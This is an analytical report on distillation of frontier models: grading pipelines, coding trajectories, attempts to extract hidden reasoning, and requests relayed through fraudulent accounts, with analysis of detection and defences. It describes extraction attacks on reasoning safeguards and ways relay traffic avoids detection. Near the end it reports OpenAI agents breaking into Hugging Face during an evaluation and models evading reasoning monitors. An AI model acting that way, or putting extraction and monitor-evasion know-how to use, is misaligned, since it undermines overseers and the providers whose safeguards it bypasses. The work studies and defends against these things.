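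A pipeline of this sort uses the teacher several times. The operator might first have it write problems and solutions, then have it find duplicates and errors in that material and in text from other sources. For preference optimisation, the teacher picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the student more likely to write the preferred answer relative to the other. The teacher doesn't have to score the answers. In the example above, it would only need to pick the answer worth 9 over either of the answers worth 4.

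Data cleaning is a borderline case of distillation, because the teacher may only decide whether to keep or delete text that someone else wrote. Lambert gives a harder case in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. A developer uses a GPT model to make training data for a small program that turns PDFs into clean text, then trains a new model on the large amount of text the program produces. Lambert asks whether the final model is distilled from GPT. He also describes preference data and answer checking for reinforcement learning as standard industry practice, and he thinks the real offence is how some Chinese companies got access and extracted hidden reasoning.

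The letter supports one part of Anthropic's account, since OpenAI also describes operators using a model's judgements as well as its answers. In testimony to the same committee, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) adds that, according to OpenAI, the attackers used its models to simulate human feedback. But OpenAI's statement about pipelines concerns "Chinese actors" in general, so it doesn't show that DeepSeek carried out every stage. The two companies' accounts may not be fully independent, because Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI companies.

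OpenAI monitors for the same range of methods. Semafor reports that the company uses machine learning and human reviewers to spot users who score its models' responses, try to extract reasoning, or generate large amounts of synthetic data. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, warned senators that many measures against distillation would probably also flag legitimate activity (Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*).

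### Whether 150,000 exchanges matter

Lambert responded to Anthropic's accusations in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026). He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 samples were barely enough for a substantive experiment and would have a negligible effect on V4, the model people then expected from it. He guessed that a small team had run the queries without much of DeepSeek's training organisation knowing.

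For the other two campaigns, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The same assumption gives 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens for DeepSeek. That estimate is probably too high, because the assumption suits long coding sessions better than grades or short rewrites. By comparison, the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 had a supervised fine-tuning set of 20 billion tokens, and Lambert says that ten times as much would be very reasonable.

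CNAS considers all three campaigns together and reaches a different conclusion. It cites the research group Epoch AI's figure of 6.4 billion tokens for R1's whole supervised fine-tuning set, and argues that the extracted material would exceed this by orders of magnitude even if divided among the three companies. This argument holds only if the companies' shares were roughly equal. Under Lambert's assumption, DeepSeek's share would be between about a quarter and three-fifths of R1's set.

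A better reply to Lambert is that token count is a poor measure of these requests' value. The thousand examples in s1 considerably raised a strong student model's competition maths score, although the researchers chose them from a much larger pool and the student had real reasoning traces to learn from. DeepSeek's set could have contained many times that number of well-chosen examples. Mahmood thinks DeepSeek's earlier distillation, for R1, probably used only a few thousand samples. If so, the company had reason to think small sets were useful, but he doesn't measure what those samples contributed.

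The value of grades is even harder to measure in tokens. A score is only one or two tokens long, but it can determine what the student learns from an answer thousands of tokens long. If all 150,000 exchanges had been single grades, they would have covered 37,500 prompts with four answers each. That is enough for a real experiment, but a long reinforcement learning run could use up that many grades quickly. An operator could instead train its own reward model on the grades, then use that model to score any number of answers without querying Claude again.

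Lambert allows for something like this. In his later post, he suggests that DeepSeek probably used the samples to initialise an internal model or run a small training experiment. He considers it extremely unlikely that Claude graded answers live during a training run, because the access was so spread out. Anthropic's mention of load balancing is slight evidence for live grading, which would need high throughput and reliability, but collecting a fixed set of grades quickly would need them too. Lambert also says that graders in reinforcement learning are "messy" and wouldn't give a large boost. That could be true because, in the worked example, one bad score was enough to reverse what the model learned.

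Both sides accept that the figure of 150,000 may be incomplete. CNAS stresses that it covers only activity that Anthropic detected, and Lambert says it is hard to know how much other use went untracked. Undetected traffic could make DeepSeek's total much larger, but nobody has shown that it did. CNAS also argues that distillation must have been helping these companies, because otherwise they would be making a remarkable strategic mistake. This is unconvincing for DeepSeek, because a company can easily afford to try 150,000 queries and find that they don't help.

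The objection is therefore strong against the claim that these exchanges account for much of DeepSeek's general ability, but weaker against the claim that they helped with a narrow task such as grading. Toner told the Senate that it is unclear from public information how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI development. Wildeford and Bearman, who want sanctions on the companies involved, also say the size of the effect is disputed.

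CNAS says that measuring the effect of distilled data directly would mean training the same Chinese model twice, with and without that data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that outside analysts can't get. For a set as small as DeepSeek's, a rougher test might be affordable. Anthropic presumably has records of the exchanges, and DeepSeek has released models whose weights anyone can download, so Anthropic could fine-tune one of them on the exchanges and see whether it improves. Anthropic's post doesn't report such a test. The test would leave out DeepSeek's private data and any traffic that Anthropic missed, but it would show whether 150,000 exchanges of this kind can noticeably change a model.

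## MiniMax and Claude: recording coding and tool use

In its February 2026 post, Anthropic attributes the largest campaign to MiniMax, another Chinese AI company. The campaign involved over 13 million exchanges, about four-fifths of the total for the three companies. It targeted agentic coding and "tool use and orchestration", which roughly means choosing tools and combining them over a long task.

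Anthropic says it identified MiniMax through request metadata and signs in the infrastructure behind the accounts, then checked the timing against MiniMax's public product roadmap. Anthropic detected the campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, the operators moved nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. The US agencies made their own claims about MiniMax in September 2026.

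Anthropic's post doesn't include the name of the MiniMax model, the name of the new Claude model or the dates of the campaign. Lambert points out on Interconnects that Anthropic also didn't say whether the traffic came through the API, the chat app or Claude Code, its coding product.

### How an agent works through a coding task

A coding agent is a model plus an ordinary program around it, called a harness. The harness first sends the model standing instructions, descriptions of the tools it can use, and the task. The model replies with a short thought and a request to use one tool. The harness carries out the request and sends back the result along with everything that came before, and the model chooses its next step. Each round is one exchange.

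*From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) used an open-source harness called OpenHands. It gave the model four tools, for reading and editing files, running commands, thinking at length, and declaring the work finished. The instructions divided the job into eight phases, from reading the task to a final review. When the model could execute the code, most runs took 20 to 60 turns.

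Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of £50 or more, but charges a customer who spends exactly £50. The model searches the code for the word "delivery" and gets two file names. It opens the first file, which contains nothing useful, and then the second, where the code waives the fee only if the total is more than 50. It writes a test with an order of exactly £50 and runs it. The test fails, which confirms the fault. The model corrects the line and runs all the tests again. They pass, and it reports that the work is finished. The process took seven tool calls to add one character, changing ">" to ">=".

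### What the student learns from the whole record

The final change alone would give a student model only a faulty line and its correction, with no training in how to find that line among thousands of others. The trajectory also includes the search, the wrong file opened along the way, and the test that confirmed the fault.

Supervised fine-tuning on a trajectory uses the same kind of penalty as before, but the student has several replies to imitate:

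L = −[log p(a₁|x) + log p(a₂|x, a₁, o₁) + … + log p(aₙ|x, a₁, o₁, …, aₙ₋₁, oₙ₋₁)]

Here x contains the opening instructions, tool descriptions and task. Each a is what the teacher wrote at one call, and each o is what the tool returned. The tool results appear only to the right of the bar, so the student receives them as input but doesn't have to predict them. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) describes this arrangement for research agents, and Ludwig and colleagues also excluded tool outputs from the penalty. In the delivery example, the student learns from seven decisions, including what to do after opening the wrong file.

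### Keeping the runs that pass

Coding also lets the collector check the teacher's work easily, without a person or model having to read the code. Once the agent has finished, the collector runs a set of tests on the changed code, keeps the trajectory if they pass, and discards it if they fail.

To get enough tasks with tests for *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) deliberately broke working open-source projects and kept only the changes that made an existing test fail. This gave them about 50,000 faults in 128 projects. They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an agent on some of these, with a limit of 75 steps and $2 per attempt, and it solved the task in 36% of 17,906 attempts. Repeated solutions to easy tasks made the student model worse, so they kept no more than three runs of any task, which left 5,016 trajectories.

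For *SWE-Next* (2026), Liang, Lyu and colleagues collected 8,454 runs from Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini and kept 3,693. Some of the kept runs went smoothly, and in others the agent failed a test and then fixed its work.

Runs that fail the tests can still be used for training. *FailForge* (2026) reports that most training pipelines discard failed runs, but it proposes a way to make training data from tasks that the agent fails every time. Ludwig and colleagues kept unsolved runs in the smaller of their two sets because it had only about 13,000 runs.

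Passing runs also vary in how useful they are. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, scored 155,144 successful runs on features such as whether the agent narrowed its search and whether its actions matched its stated intentions. In two passing runs on the same task, one agent took 36 steps, while the other took 73 and had many commands interrupted. The researchers trained copies of one student model on 1,024 runs each. The copy trained on the best runs scored 27.6% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 24.8% for random runs, 21.8% for the worst, and 24.4% with no extra training. They trained each copy only once, and the best runs' lead over random ones was 14 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so some of it may be chance.

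### What trajectories have done for open models

The table shows SWE-bench Verified scores before and after training on trajectories. The starting score for Ludwig and colleagues' student is the one Liang and colleagues report for the same model.

| Study | Trajectories | Teacher | Student | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 5,016 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 6.8 to 40.2 |
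| Liang and colleagues | 3,693 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 1.8 to 17.4 |
| Liang and colleagues | 3,693 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 4.0 to 30.0 |
| Raoof and colleagues | 100,000 | GLM-4.7 | Qwen3-32B | 29.1 to 54.0 |
| Ludwig and colleagues | about 313,000 | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 7.0 to 62.2 |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the teams used different harnesses and teachers. Ludwig and colleagues also removed each project's later history, where an agent might find the real fix. They note that most of the results they compare with theirs don't specify whether the agent could find the fix there.

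A few thousand trajectories are enough for a large gain, but progress is slower after that. *Skywork-SWE* (2025) reports training the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder on 8,209 successful runs, and Ludwig and colleagues list the resulting model at 38.0%. When Ludwig and colleagues increased the number of tasks for their 14-billion-parameter student from 4,000 to 150,000, its score rose from 42.1% to 49.1%, improving fastest below 32,000 tasks.

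Some of the early gain probably comes from learning to operate a harness. A model that can already write code may still do badly on these tasks if it doesn't know when to search, edit or run a test. Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that a broadly similar kind of narrow imitation was feasible, though their tasks were much simpler.

Other developers can also reuse a published set without sending Claude new queries. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) describes training a 72-billion-parameter model on Yang and colleagues' 5,016 public Claude trajectories, which brought it to 48.6%. The model belongs to the Kimi family made by Moonshot, the third company in Anthropic's post.

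### How many tasks are in 13 million exchanges

One grade from Claude may take a single exchange, but a coding task can take dozens. If, for illustration, each task takes 40 calls and yields one trajectory, 13 million exchanges make 325,000 trajectories. With 20 calls per task it would be 650,000, and with 60 about 217,000. This also assumes that Anthropic counts every call as an exchange, which it doesn't specify in its post.

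Filtering out failed runs would reduce the total further. If 36% of the 325,000 runs passed their tests, as in Yang and colleagues' collection, the operators would have 117,000 left. That is 23 times the size of Yang and colleagues' final set and slightly larger than the set Raoof and colleagues used.

Counting each step as a separate call also makes small collections look large. Liang and colleagues allowed up to 40 steps in each of their 8,454 runs, so they may have made as many as 338,000 calls to produce 3,693 training examples. That would be more than twice the number of exchanges Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek.

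Token counts can also mislead. Lambert estimated that the MiniMax and Moonshot campaigns together totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. MiniMax's share would be 130 to 325 billion. If the estimate covers everything sent and received, most of it is repetition, because the harness resends the whole history with every call.

Li and colleagues' random sample of passing runs, which averaged 41 steps and about 27,000 tokens, allows a rough correction. If a 40-call run grows steadily to 27,000 tokens, the average call contains about 14,000, which is within Lambert's range, and the calls total about 550,000. But the collector needs only one copy of the finished record, so 325,000 runs would yield about 9 billion tokens of training material from roughly 180 billion tokens of traffic. The true figure could be several times higher, since Li and colleagues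 left out runs longer than about 33,000 tokens.

Nine billion tokens is less than half the size of Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning set and only somewhat larger than R1's. CNAS's argument that the extracted material far exceeded R1's set therefore depends on how much of the traffic was repeated text.

Lambert thinks the amount he estimated could meaningfully improve a model's later training, and that Claude had become a more valuable teacher because of its skill as an agent. He still doubts distillation was crucial for these companies. In his later post, he describes supervised fine-tuning as the start of a long process that involves more filtering and extensive reinforcement learning. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, similarly argues that distilled data mostly gives a model its starting behaviour, and that the large gains come from reinforcement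 learning on tasks with checkable answers. Neither post measures how much MiniMax gained.

### Why the traffic resembles a coding product

Repeated wording would help a provider spot a batch like Alpaca's, but it is a poor sign of extraction in agentic coding, because a coding product sends the same long instructions and tool descriptions for every user. Requests from two unrelated users can begin with pages of identical text and differ only in the task and the code.

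A collector has good reason to send ordinary-looking requests even when not trying to hide. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and agent work, says that its developers matched the instructions, tool definitions and message formats in the training data to those used in deployment, and that mismatches made the agent substantially worse. A collector who wants a student model to work well in a popular harness would therefore benefit from recording the teacher model in that harness, where the collector's requests will look like other users' requests.

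The provider sees many of the agent's failed tests and corrections because the harness sends them back as tool results, but programmers' agents also routinely fail tests and correct themselves. The collector's final check can still take place where the provider can't see it, as with the question sets.

Some differences might still show up. The collection that Li and colleagues used contains 258,134 runs on 51,201 tasks, about five per task. A programmer rarely asks for the same fix five times from the same starting point. Collectors may also stop every run at a fixed number of steps and draw their tasks from well-known public projects. But developers who test coding agents do these things too. Raoof and colleagues, for instance, ran each benchmark task three times to get more reliable scores.

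### What the switch to a new model shows

Anthropic presents the rapid move to its new model as an attempt to capture the latest capabilities. That is a reasonable interpretation, since a newer model may solve tasks that the old one couldn't and so give a collector better examples. But ordinary customers want better results too, and a coding product can move all its users to a new model by changing one default setting. Anthropic doesn't report what share of other heavy coding customers moved as much of their traffic in the same 24 hours, so readers can't tell how unusual the switch was.

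A collector would also have reason to hesitate before switching. Raoof and colleagues found that the model with the best benchmark scores isn't necessarily the best teacher, and Lambert says that leading open projects have struggled to use the strongest models in their training recipes. A careful collector might test the new model before moving half the work to it. But more than half of the traffic stayed where it was, at least for the first day, which would fit a large trial.

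If many accounts with supposedly unrelated owners changed models at the same moment, that would be good evidence of a single operator, but weaker evidence of what the operator wanted. MiniMax's own engineers could have been using Claude to write software, which would break Anthropic's access rules without being extraction. If each engineer gave an agent 25 tasks a day at 40 calls each, or 1,000 exchanges, 200 engineers would reach 13 million exchanges in 65 working days. They would probably try a new model on the day it came out, and they would be busiest before a product launch, so neither the model change nor the match with MiniMax's roadmap rules out ordinary software work.

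Anthropic says that the volume, structure and focus of the prompts in all three campaigns differed from normal use, but it published no MiniMax prompts that would let outsiders check. It would be useful to know whether the operators gave the new model tasks that the old one had already completed. A collector might do that to replace old trajectories with better ones. An engineer whose code already works has little reason to repeat a task, except perhaps on a small sample to compare the two models.

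## Gemini and OpenAI's models: requests for hidden reasoning

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write reasoning for answers that already existed. In 2026, Google and OpenAI each described a campaign to obtain the reasoning traces their models actually wrote while working on problems. Both companies normally show users only a summary of these traces.

### What a summary leaves out

Providers of closed models hide the full text of their models' reasoning so that other developers can't train on it, as The Indian Express's *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?* explains. They didn't always hide it. The s1 team collected about 59,000 reasoning traces from a Gemini model just by sending it questions.

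Suppose a user asks whether 391 is prime. The trace might try 7 (7 × 55 = 385, remainder 6), then 11 (remainder 6), then 13 (remainder 1), and then find that 17 × 23 = 391. The answer would be "No, it is 17 × 23". A summary might read "I tried small primes and found that 17 divides the number".

The penalty from supervised fine-tuning shows what the full trace adds. Write x for the question, r for the trace and a for the answer:

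Answer only: L = −log p(a|x)

Trace and answer: L = −log p(r|x) − log p(a|x, r)

If the student has a one-in-a-hundred chance of writing the right factors straight away, the first penalty is about 4.6. The easiest way to reduce it may be to memorise that 391 is 17 × 23, which doesn't help with any other number. In the second formula, the answer is almost certain once the trace has reached 17 × 23 = 391, so the last term is close to zero and nearly all the penalty comes from the trace. That penalty is spread over small divisions that the student can almost do already and can reuse on other numbers.

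The summary falls in between. It gives the student the strategy but leaves out how to carry out each check and when to stop (after 19, because 23 × 23 is more than 391). A capable student can work out the missing steps in simple arithmetic, but in a long proof or a search for a software flaw, they may be the hard part. The Frontier Model Forum considers collecting reasoning traces one of the most urgent forms of adversarial distillation.

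### Gemini and the language of its "thinking content"

The campaign Google Threat Intelligence Group described in February 2026 consisted of over 100,000 prompts. Google published one line from them, which required the language of Gemini's "thinking content" to be "strictly consistent with the main language of the user input".

A software company might write the same line if its app shows customers in Korea the model's summarised reasoning while they wait, because English reasoning under a Korean question would look like a fault. The line contains no request for Gemini to reveal anything, and "thinking content" could mean the summary that customers are allowed to see.

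Google nevertheless presents the campaign as an attempt to coerce Gemini into writing out its full reasoning, but doesn't explain how a rule about language would achieve that. Its quotation starts with an ellipsis, so other instructions may have come first. The rule would still be useful to an extractor, because a student model that imitates English traces learns to reason in English, and translating the traces afterwards would cost money and introduce mistakes.

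Google inferred the purpose from the questions that came with the instruction. It says their breadth suggests an attempt to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English across a wide variety of tasks. A localised banking app would combine the language rule with questions about banking. Someone who combines it with questions about algebra, law, medicine and programming seems to be choosing prompts that cover reasoning in general.

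The wide range of topics is ambiguous evidence of extraction, because a general-purpose chatbot for Korean speakers would also send Gemini questions on all kinds of subjects, as would a researcher testing it on a translated benchmark. Google doesn't report how many accounts sent the prompts, over what period, or how often legitimate developers use similar wording. A hundred thousand prompts in one week from a few new accounts would be much more suspicious than the same number over a year from an established app.

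The volume would be enough for a substantial training set. An even split across ten languages would give 10,000 questions in each, ten times as many as in s1's final set.

Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and "lowered the risk of this particular attack", protecting the internal traces. That wording leaves open whether any traces got out, and Google gives no count. It is a little odd that an attack Google recognised in real time reached 100,000 prompts. The operators may have continued after Google began protecting the traces, or Google may have found many of the prompts later.

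Even if every trace stayed hidden, the operators may have kept the answers and summaries, which can be used for supervised fine-tuning. Google says it has real-time defences that can make a student model trained on Gemini's outputs perform worse, but it didn't say whether it used them here or who was responsible. Google attributes the extraction attempts it sees to researchers and private companies around the world, while Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly accused Chinese companies.

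### OpenAI's campaign of July 2026

In the campaign that OpenAI disclosed on 30 September, operators tried to make its models restate protected reasoning in readable form. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, the activity began at low volume on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI recorded 16,000 requests that fitted an extraction pattern, from more than 4,000 users. It had fully disrupted the campaign by 28 July.

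OpenAI also found a related cluster of more than 15,000 users. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports that this larger number came from further investigation, while CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) says the number of suspicious users had grown to that level by 28 July. The first account would mean that OpenAI's initial search missed most of the users involved, and the second would mean that the campaign was still spreading when OpenAI stopped it.

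At the peak, the average user sent about four of these requests in two days, far fewer messages than many people send a chatbot in an evening. Asking a model about its reasoning is also common. A user who wants to know why the model chose one method over another can get a new explanation without seeing the protected trace. According to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, OpenAI trains its models to keep giving such explanations while refusing to reveal the trace.

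OpenAI says the requests were "not necessarily successful" and hasn't published a success rate. The operators would have got 16 traces in those two days if one request in a thousand worked, and 1,600 if one in ten did, which is more than s1's final set contains, though the traces were perhaps less carefully chosen.

Tom's Hardware points out that OpenAI also didn't specify which models the operators targeted. OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, but doesn't say how many of the users belonged to that cluster. It also isn't sure that all the operators were a single actor. CyberScoop notes that OpenAI's post gives no technical evidence for the link to Moonshot, and OpenAI told the publication that it was withholding further information "for security reasons". Outsiders can't check the attribution without that evidence,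 though publishing it might well help operators avoid detection.

Business Today suggests that Moonshot may have used OpenAI's models to help train Kimi K3. Most of the known traffic came too late for that, because Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, eight days before the spike. Only the low-volume requests of early July could have contributed, and by then the training was presumably almost finished. Moonshot had already denied in July that K3 came from distillation.

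Moonshot could have used the material for a later model. In October The Information reported, citing people with direct knowledge, that Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied heavily on outputs from GPT-6 Astra to train newer models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro. That would be a separate campaign, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. IBTimes UK notes that no independently published server logs, account records or training data have established the claim.

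In early July, a team from the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute, the safety group MATS Research and the security company Snyk recovered hidden reasoning traces from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. After the companies acknowledged the team's report, the researchers could no longer repeat the attacks.

The same team compared several models' outputs on 90 questions, according to The Indian Express. For certain prompts, Moonshot's Kimi K3 produced text strikingly similar to the hidden traces of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A DeepSeek model and Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines, showed no such similarity to Claude. The results suggest distillation, and Anthropic has separately accused Moonshot of extracting Claude's reasoning, but the researchers wrote that their work "cannot causally establish distillation". Moonshot might, for example, have trained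 on traces that someone else had extracted and posted online.

### Exact traces compared with visible material

The case for hiding traces depends on how much a student model gains from them beyond what it could learn from output any user can see. In November, OpenAI described an internal experiment on this. Each training run started from the same pretrained student and used a teacher model's work on coding and defensive security tasks. One version trained on what users normally see (final answers, reasoning summaries and tool interactions), while the other had access to the teacher's exact reasoning traces.

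OpenAI tested the students on cybersecurity after supervised fine-tuning, then gave them a small amount of reinforcement learning and tested them again. The second result depended on the inference budget, the amount of computation a model may use while answering. For a reasoning model, that is mostly the number of tokens it can write. The table is based on OKdiario's account.

| Stage of training | Inference budget | Student that did better |
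|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | Not specified | Usually the one with exact traces |
| After reinforcement learning | Largest tested | The one with exact traces |
| After reinforcement learning | Smaller | The one with visible material only |

Other accounts of the second stage omit details about the inference budget. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the advantage of exact traces persisted "at higher inference budgets" but doesn't mention that the other student did better at lower ones. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, doesn't mention the budget, which makes the advantage sound as if it held at every budget.

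Length is one possible explanation for the split. Suppose the student that saw exact traces has learned to check its work carefully and needs 12,000 tokens for a problem, while the other takes a rougher approach and needs 5,000. Only the second student would finish within a limit of 8,000 tokens, but both would finish within 20,000, and the careful one may then get more problems right. Reinforcement learning would also narrow the gap, because it lets the second student develop its reasoning through practice. That would fit Lambert's view that distilled data mainly gives a model its starting point.

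OpenAI concludes that protecting reasoning may limit the transfer of offensive cyber capabilities. The results support this best for someone who can afford the largest computation budget, which is an important case because an attacker with a valuable target may be willing to pay for a lot of computation. But in this experiment, a developer who wanted a cheap, fast model would have done better with the material OpenAI already shows to everyone.

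The comparison may also understate the value of traces in other subjects. Both students received the teacher's interactions with tools, which in coding already reveal much of how the teacher worked. A mathematics problem may leave no such record, so hiding the trace could withhold more from a student. The experiment also doesn't measure what the summaries contribute, because both students received some account of the reasoning. OKdiario and Asianet Newsable report which student did better but not by how much, so it is hard to judge how much protection hiding the traces provides.

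### OpenAI's tests of its own defences

OpenAI strengthened its protections in GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which it released on 17 November. It trained the models to recognise and refuse extraction attempts, added classifiers (smaller models that sort text into categories) to screen prompts and outputs, and changed its API. It then measured how often attackers could recover protected reasoning.

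| What the attacker tried to recover | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier prompt | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current prompt | 22.9% | 0.9% |

In this adaptive test, the attackers were AI models that could change their approach in response to what the target did. They worked under "black-box" conditions, seeing only the system's inputs and outputs. *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that OpenAI pooled the results from six attacking models.

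An adaptive test is more demanding than a fixed list of known attacks, and the drops are large, but OpenAI designed the attacks, defined success and ran the test on its own product. The test can't include a technique that neither OpenAI nor its attacking models thought of, and real operators had found one such technique in July. Pooling the results also hides differences between attackers. If all six made the same number of attempts, an average of 0.2% could result from five never succeeding and the sixth succeeding 1.2% of the time.

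The comparison changes both the model and its safeguards, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. OKdiario reports that OpenAI is bringing some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra as well. Testing that model with the new safeguards would help separate the two effects.

The figures also can't be used to estimate the July campaign's missing success rate, because the operators were using earlier models and their own methods, while OpenAI's automated attackers were presumably designed to be as effective as possible. Even a low success rate may not be enough to stop a large campaign. If every attempt had a 0.2% chance of success, a million attempts would produce about 2,000 traces, although they would also give the provider many more opportunities to notice the campaign.

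Anthropic has reported a similar effect from its own defences. According to IBTimes UK, the company said early evidence suggested that new safeguards had cut the data harvested by distillers by 90% to 99%, and the reasoning tokens they extracted by a factor of 10 to 100. These figures are probably not independent, because a 90% fall is a tenfold reduction and a 99% fall is a hundredfold one. Unnamed sources also claimed that Anthropic's restrictions pushed Chinese companies towards OpenAI, whose defences were looser. If so, some of the extraction that Anthropic prevented moved to OpenAI.

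### The cost to people who run agents

Hiding reasoning also affects customers who have no interest in training a model. O'Shei, who works on AI and robotics, objects that users pay for reasoning tokens and need them to trace what an agent has done. He concedes that a reasoning trace isn't completely reliable, but says it often gives the first sign that an autonomous process is going wrong. He argues that without it, a faulty process runs longer before anyone notices.

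For example, a company might ask an agent to delete old test records. If the agent writes in its trace that the live customer database must be the test copy because the names are similar, a person or program reading the full trace could stop it before it deletes anything. A reader of the summary might see only that the agent had "identified the database to clean". The record of tool use would also show the mistake, but perhaps only after the deletion had started.

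An investigation in the summer of 2026 gives the objection some support. After OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation, outside groups examined what the agents had done. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, led its inquiry. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026), he wrote that a lack of reasoning transcripts would have greatly hindered the inquiry. His comment is about investigating agents afterwards, whereas O'Shei mainly wants to stop them while they are running. O'Shei also gives no figures on how often a full trace reveals a fault that a summary would miss.

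OpenAI maintains that it can withhold reasoning traces from customers and still use them for safety. It monitors its models' reasoning itself, and in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra it calls preserving its ability to do so a core research goal. Customers still have the summaries, the tool records and the explanations the model gives on request.

This answers only part of the objection. OpenAI can look for signs that an agent is trying to escape its controls or help with an attack, but it may not know which of a customer's databases is the live one. An explanation the model writes afterwards, on request, is also a weaker check than the original trace.

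Even full traces are becoming a less dependable check. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra-class models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, though its evidence came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to try. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card (OpenAI's published safety report) for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, which was better than its predecessor at evading this monitoring in some tests. He thinks such monitoring has little value left where it matters most, but accepts that monitors can still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape when they have access to both the reasoning and the actions.

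That weakens O'Shei's argument when a model is deliberately concealing something, but not when it has misunderstood. An agent that confuses two databases has no reason to hide the mistake, so the error would probably still appear in its trace. Judging by Greenblatt's comment, his team had the transcripts it needed, so a provider can hide reasoning from the public and still release it to investigators. But a business whose agent deletes the wrong database would depend on the provider's willingness to release the reasoning to it too.

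## Moonshot and Claude: relaying real customers' requests

Anthropic has described two Moonshot campaigns against Claude. In its February 2026 post, Anthropic attributed over 3.4 million exchanges to the company, more than to DeepSeek but far fewer than to MiniMax. The exchanges targeted tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision and computer use, in which an agent operates a screen, mouse and keyboard. The operators used hundreds of fraudulent accounts of varied types, which made the accounts harder to recognise as one operation. Anthropic says it linked the campaign to Moonshot through request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff. In a later phase, the operators tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

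Anthropic described the other campaign in September. In that campaign, many of the prompts came from Moonshot's customers, who had written them for their own purposes.

### What Moonshot relayed

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Moonshot forwarded requests from Kimi users to Claude and showed them Claude's replies. In one ten-day period, it relayed almost 300,000 requests, most of them to Anthropic's Opus models. It sent them through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

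The report attributes over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July 2026 but doesn't specify how many were relayed. Relaying at the same rate for all three months would have produced about 2.8 million requests, or 12% of the total. The rest could include requests from heavier relaying at other times or prompts that Moonshot wrote itself.

Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded the requests silently and that the users thought they were using Kimi, but it also says it doesn't know whether Moonshot notified them. NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* leaves out this uncertainty. The users' requests do suggest they didn't know Claude was involved. One engineer, working on a system for a Chinese state-owned enterprise, revealed internal code and working credentials from several companies. Another user, who Anthropic thinks is probably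 affiliated with the Chinese military, submitted surveillance data about one person. Neither is likely to have wanted an American company to see this material.

Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of the relayed exchanges and built a pipeline to recover Claude's hidden reasoning from them, which it wanted for training its own models. Anthropic can more easily support the claim about recovering reasoning than the claim about training, because Moonshot had to send material from the saved exchanges back to Claude in new sessions, where Anthropic could see it, while any training took place on Moonshot's side. In the report, Anthropic names three versions of Qwen that it says Alibaba trained with Claude's reasoning, but it doesn't name any of Moonshot's Kimi models.

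### Why the requests look like normal use

In February, Anthropic listed the hallmarks of a distillation attack as massive volume in a few areas, highly repetitive structures, and content that matches what is most valuable for training. Relayed requests may show none of these. One customer might paste half an error message without naming the programming language, while another might ask for a polite email to a landlord and then ask for a different tone. The content of these requests is normal use because the customers want the error fixed and the email written.

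The timing is natural too, since people send more requests during working hours. Singapore is in the same time zone as China and Japan is only an hour ahead, so Chinese customers' working hours would fit the accounts' apparent locations. The volume wouldn't stand out either. Spread evenly, 300,000 requests come to about 56 per account over ten days, or five or six a day, and a coding agent can use more than that on one small task.

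A provider therefore has to look at how the requests reach it. Like a coding harness, chat software usually resends the whole conversation with each turn, so a relay can send every turn through a different account. The provider might then receive the fourth turn of a conversation from an account that never sent the first three. It might also find that an account registered to one person in Osaka sends requests about code for several unrelated Chinese companies. A business that builds a product on Claude also passes on many people's requests, but it doesn't normally need thousands of accounts under false names.

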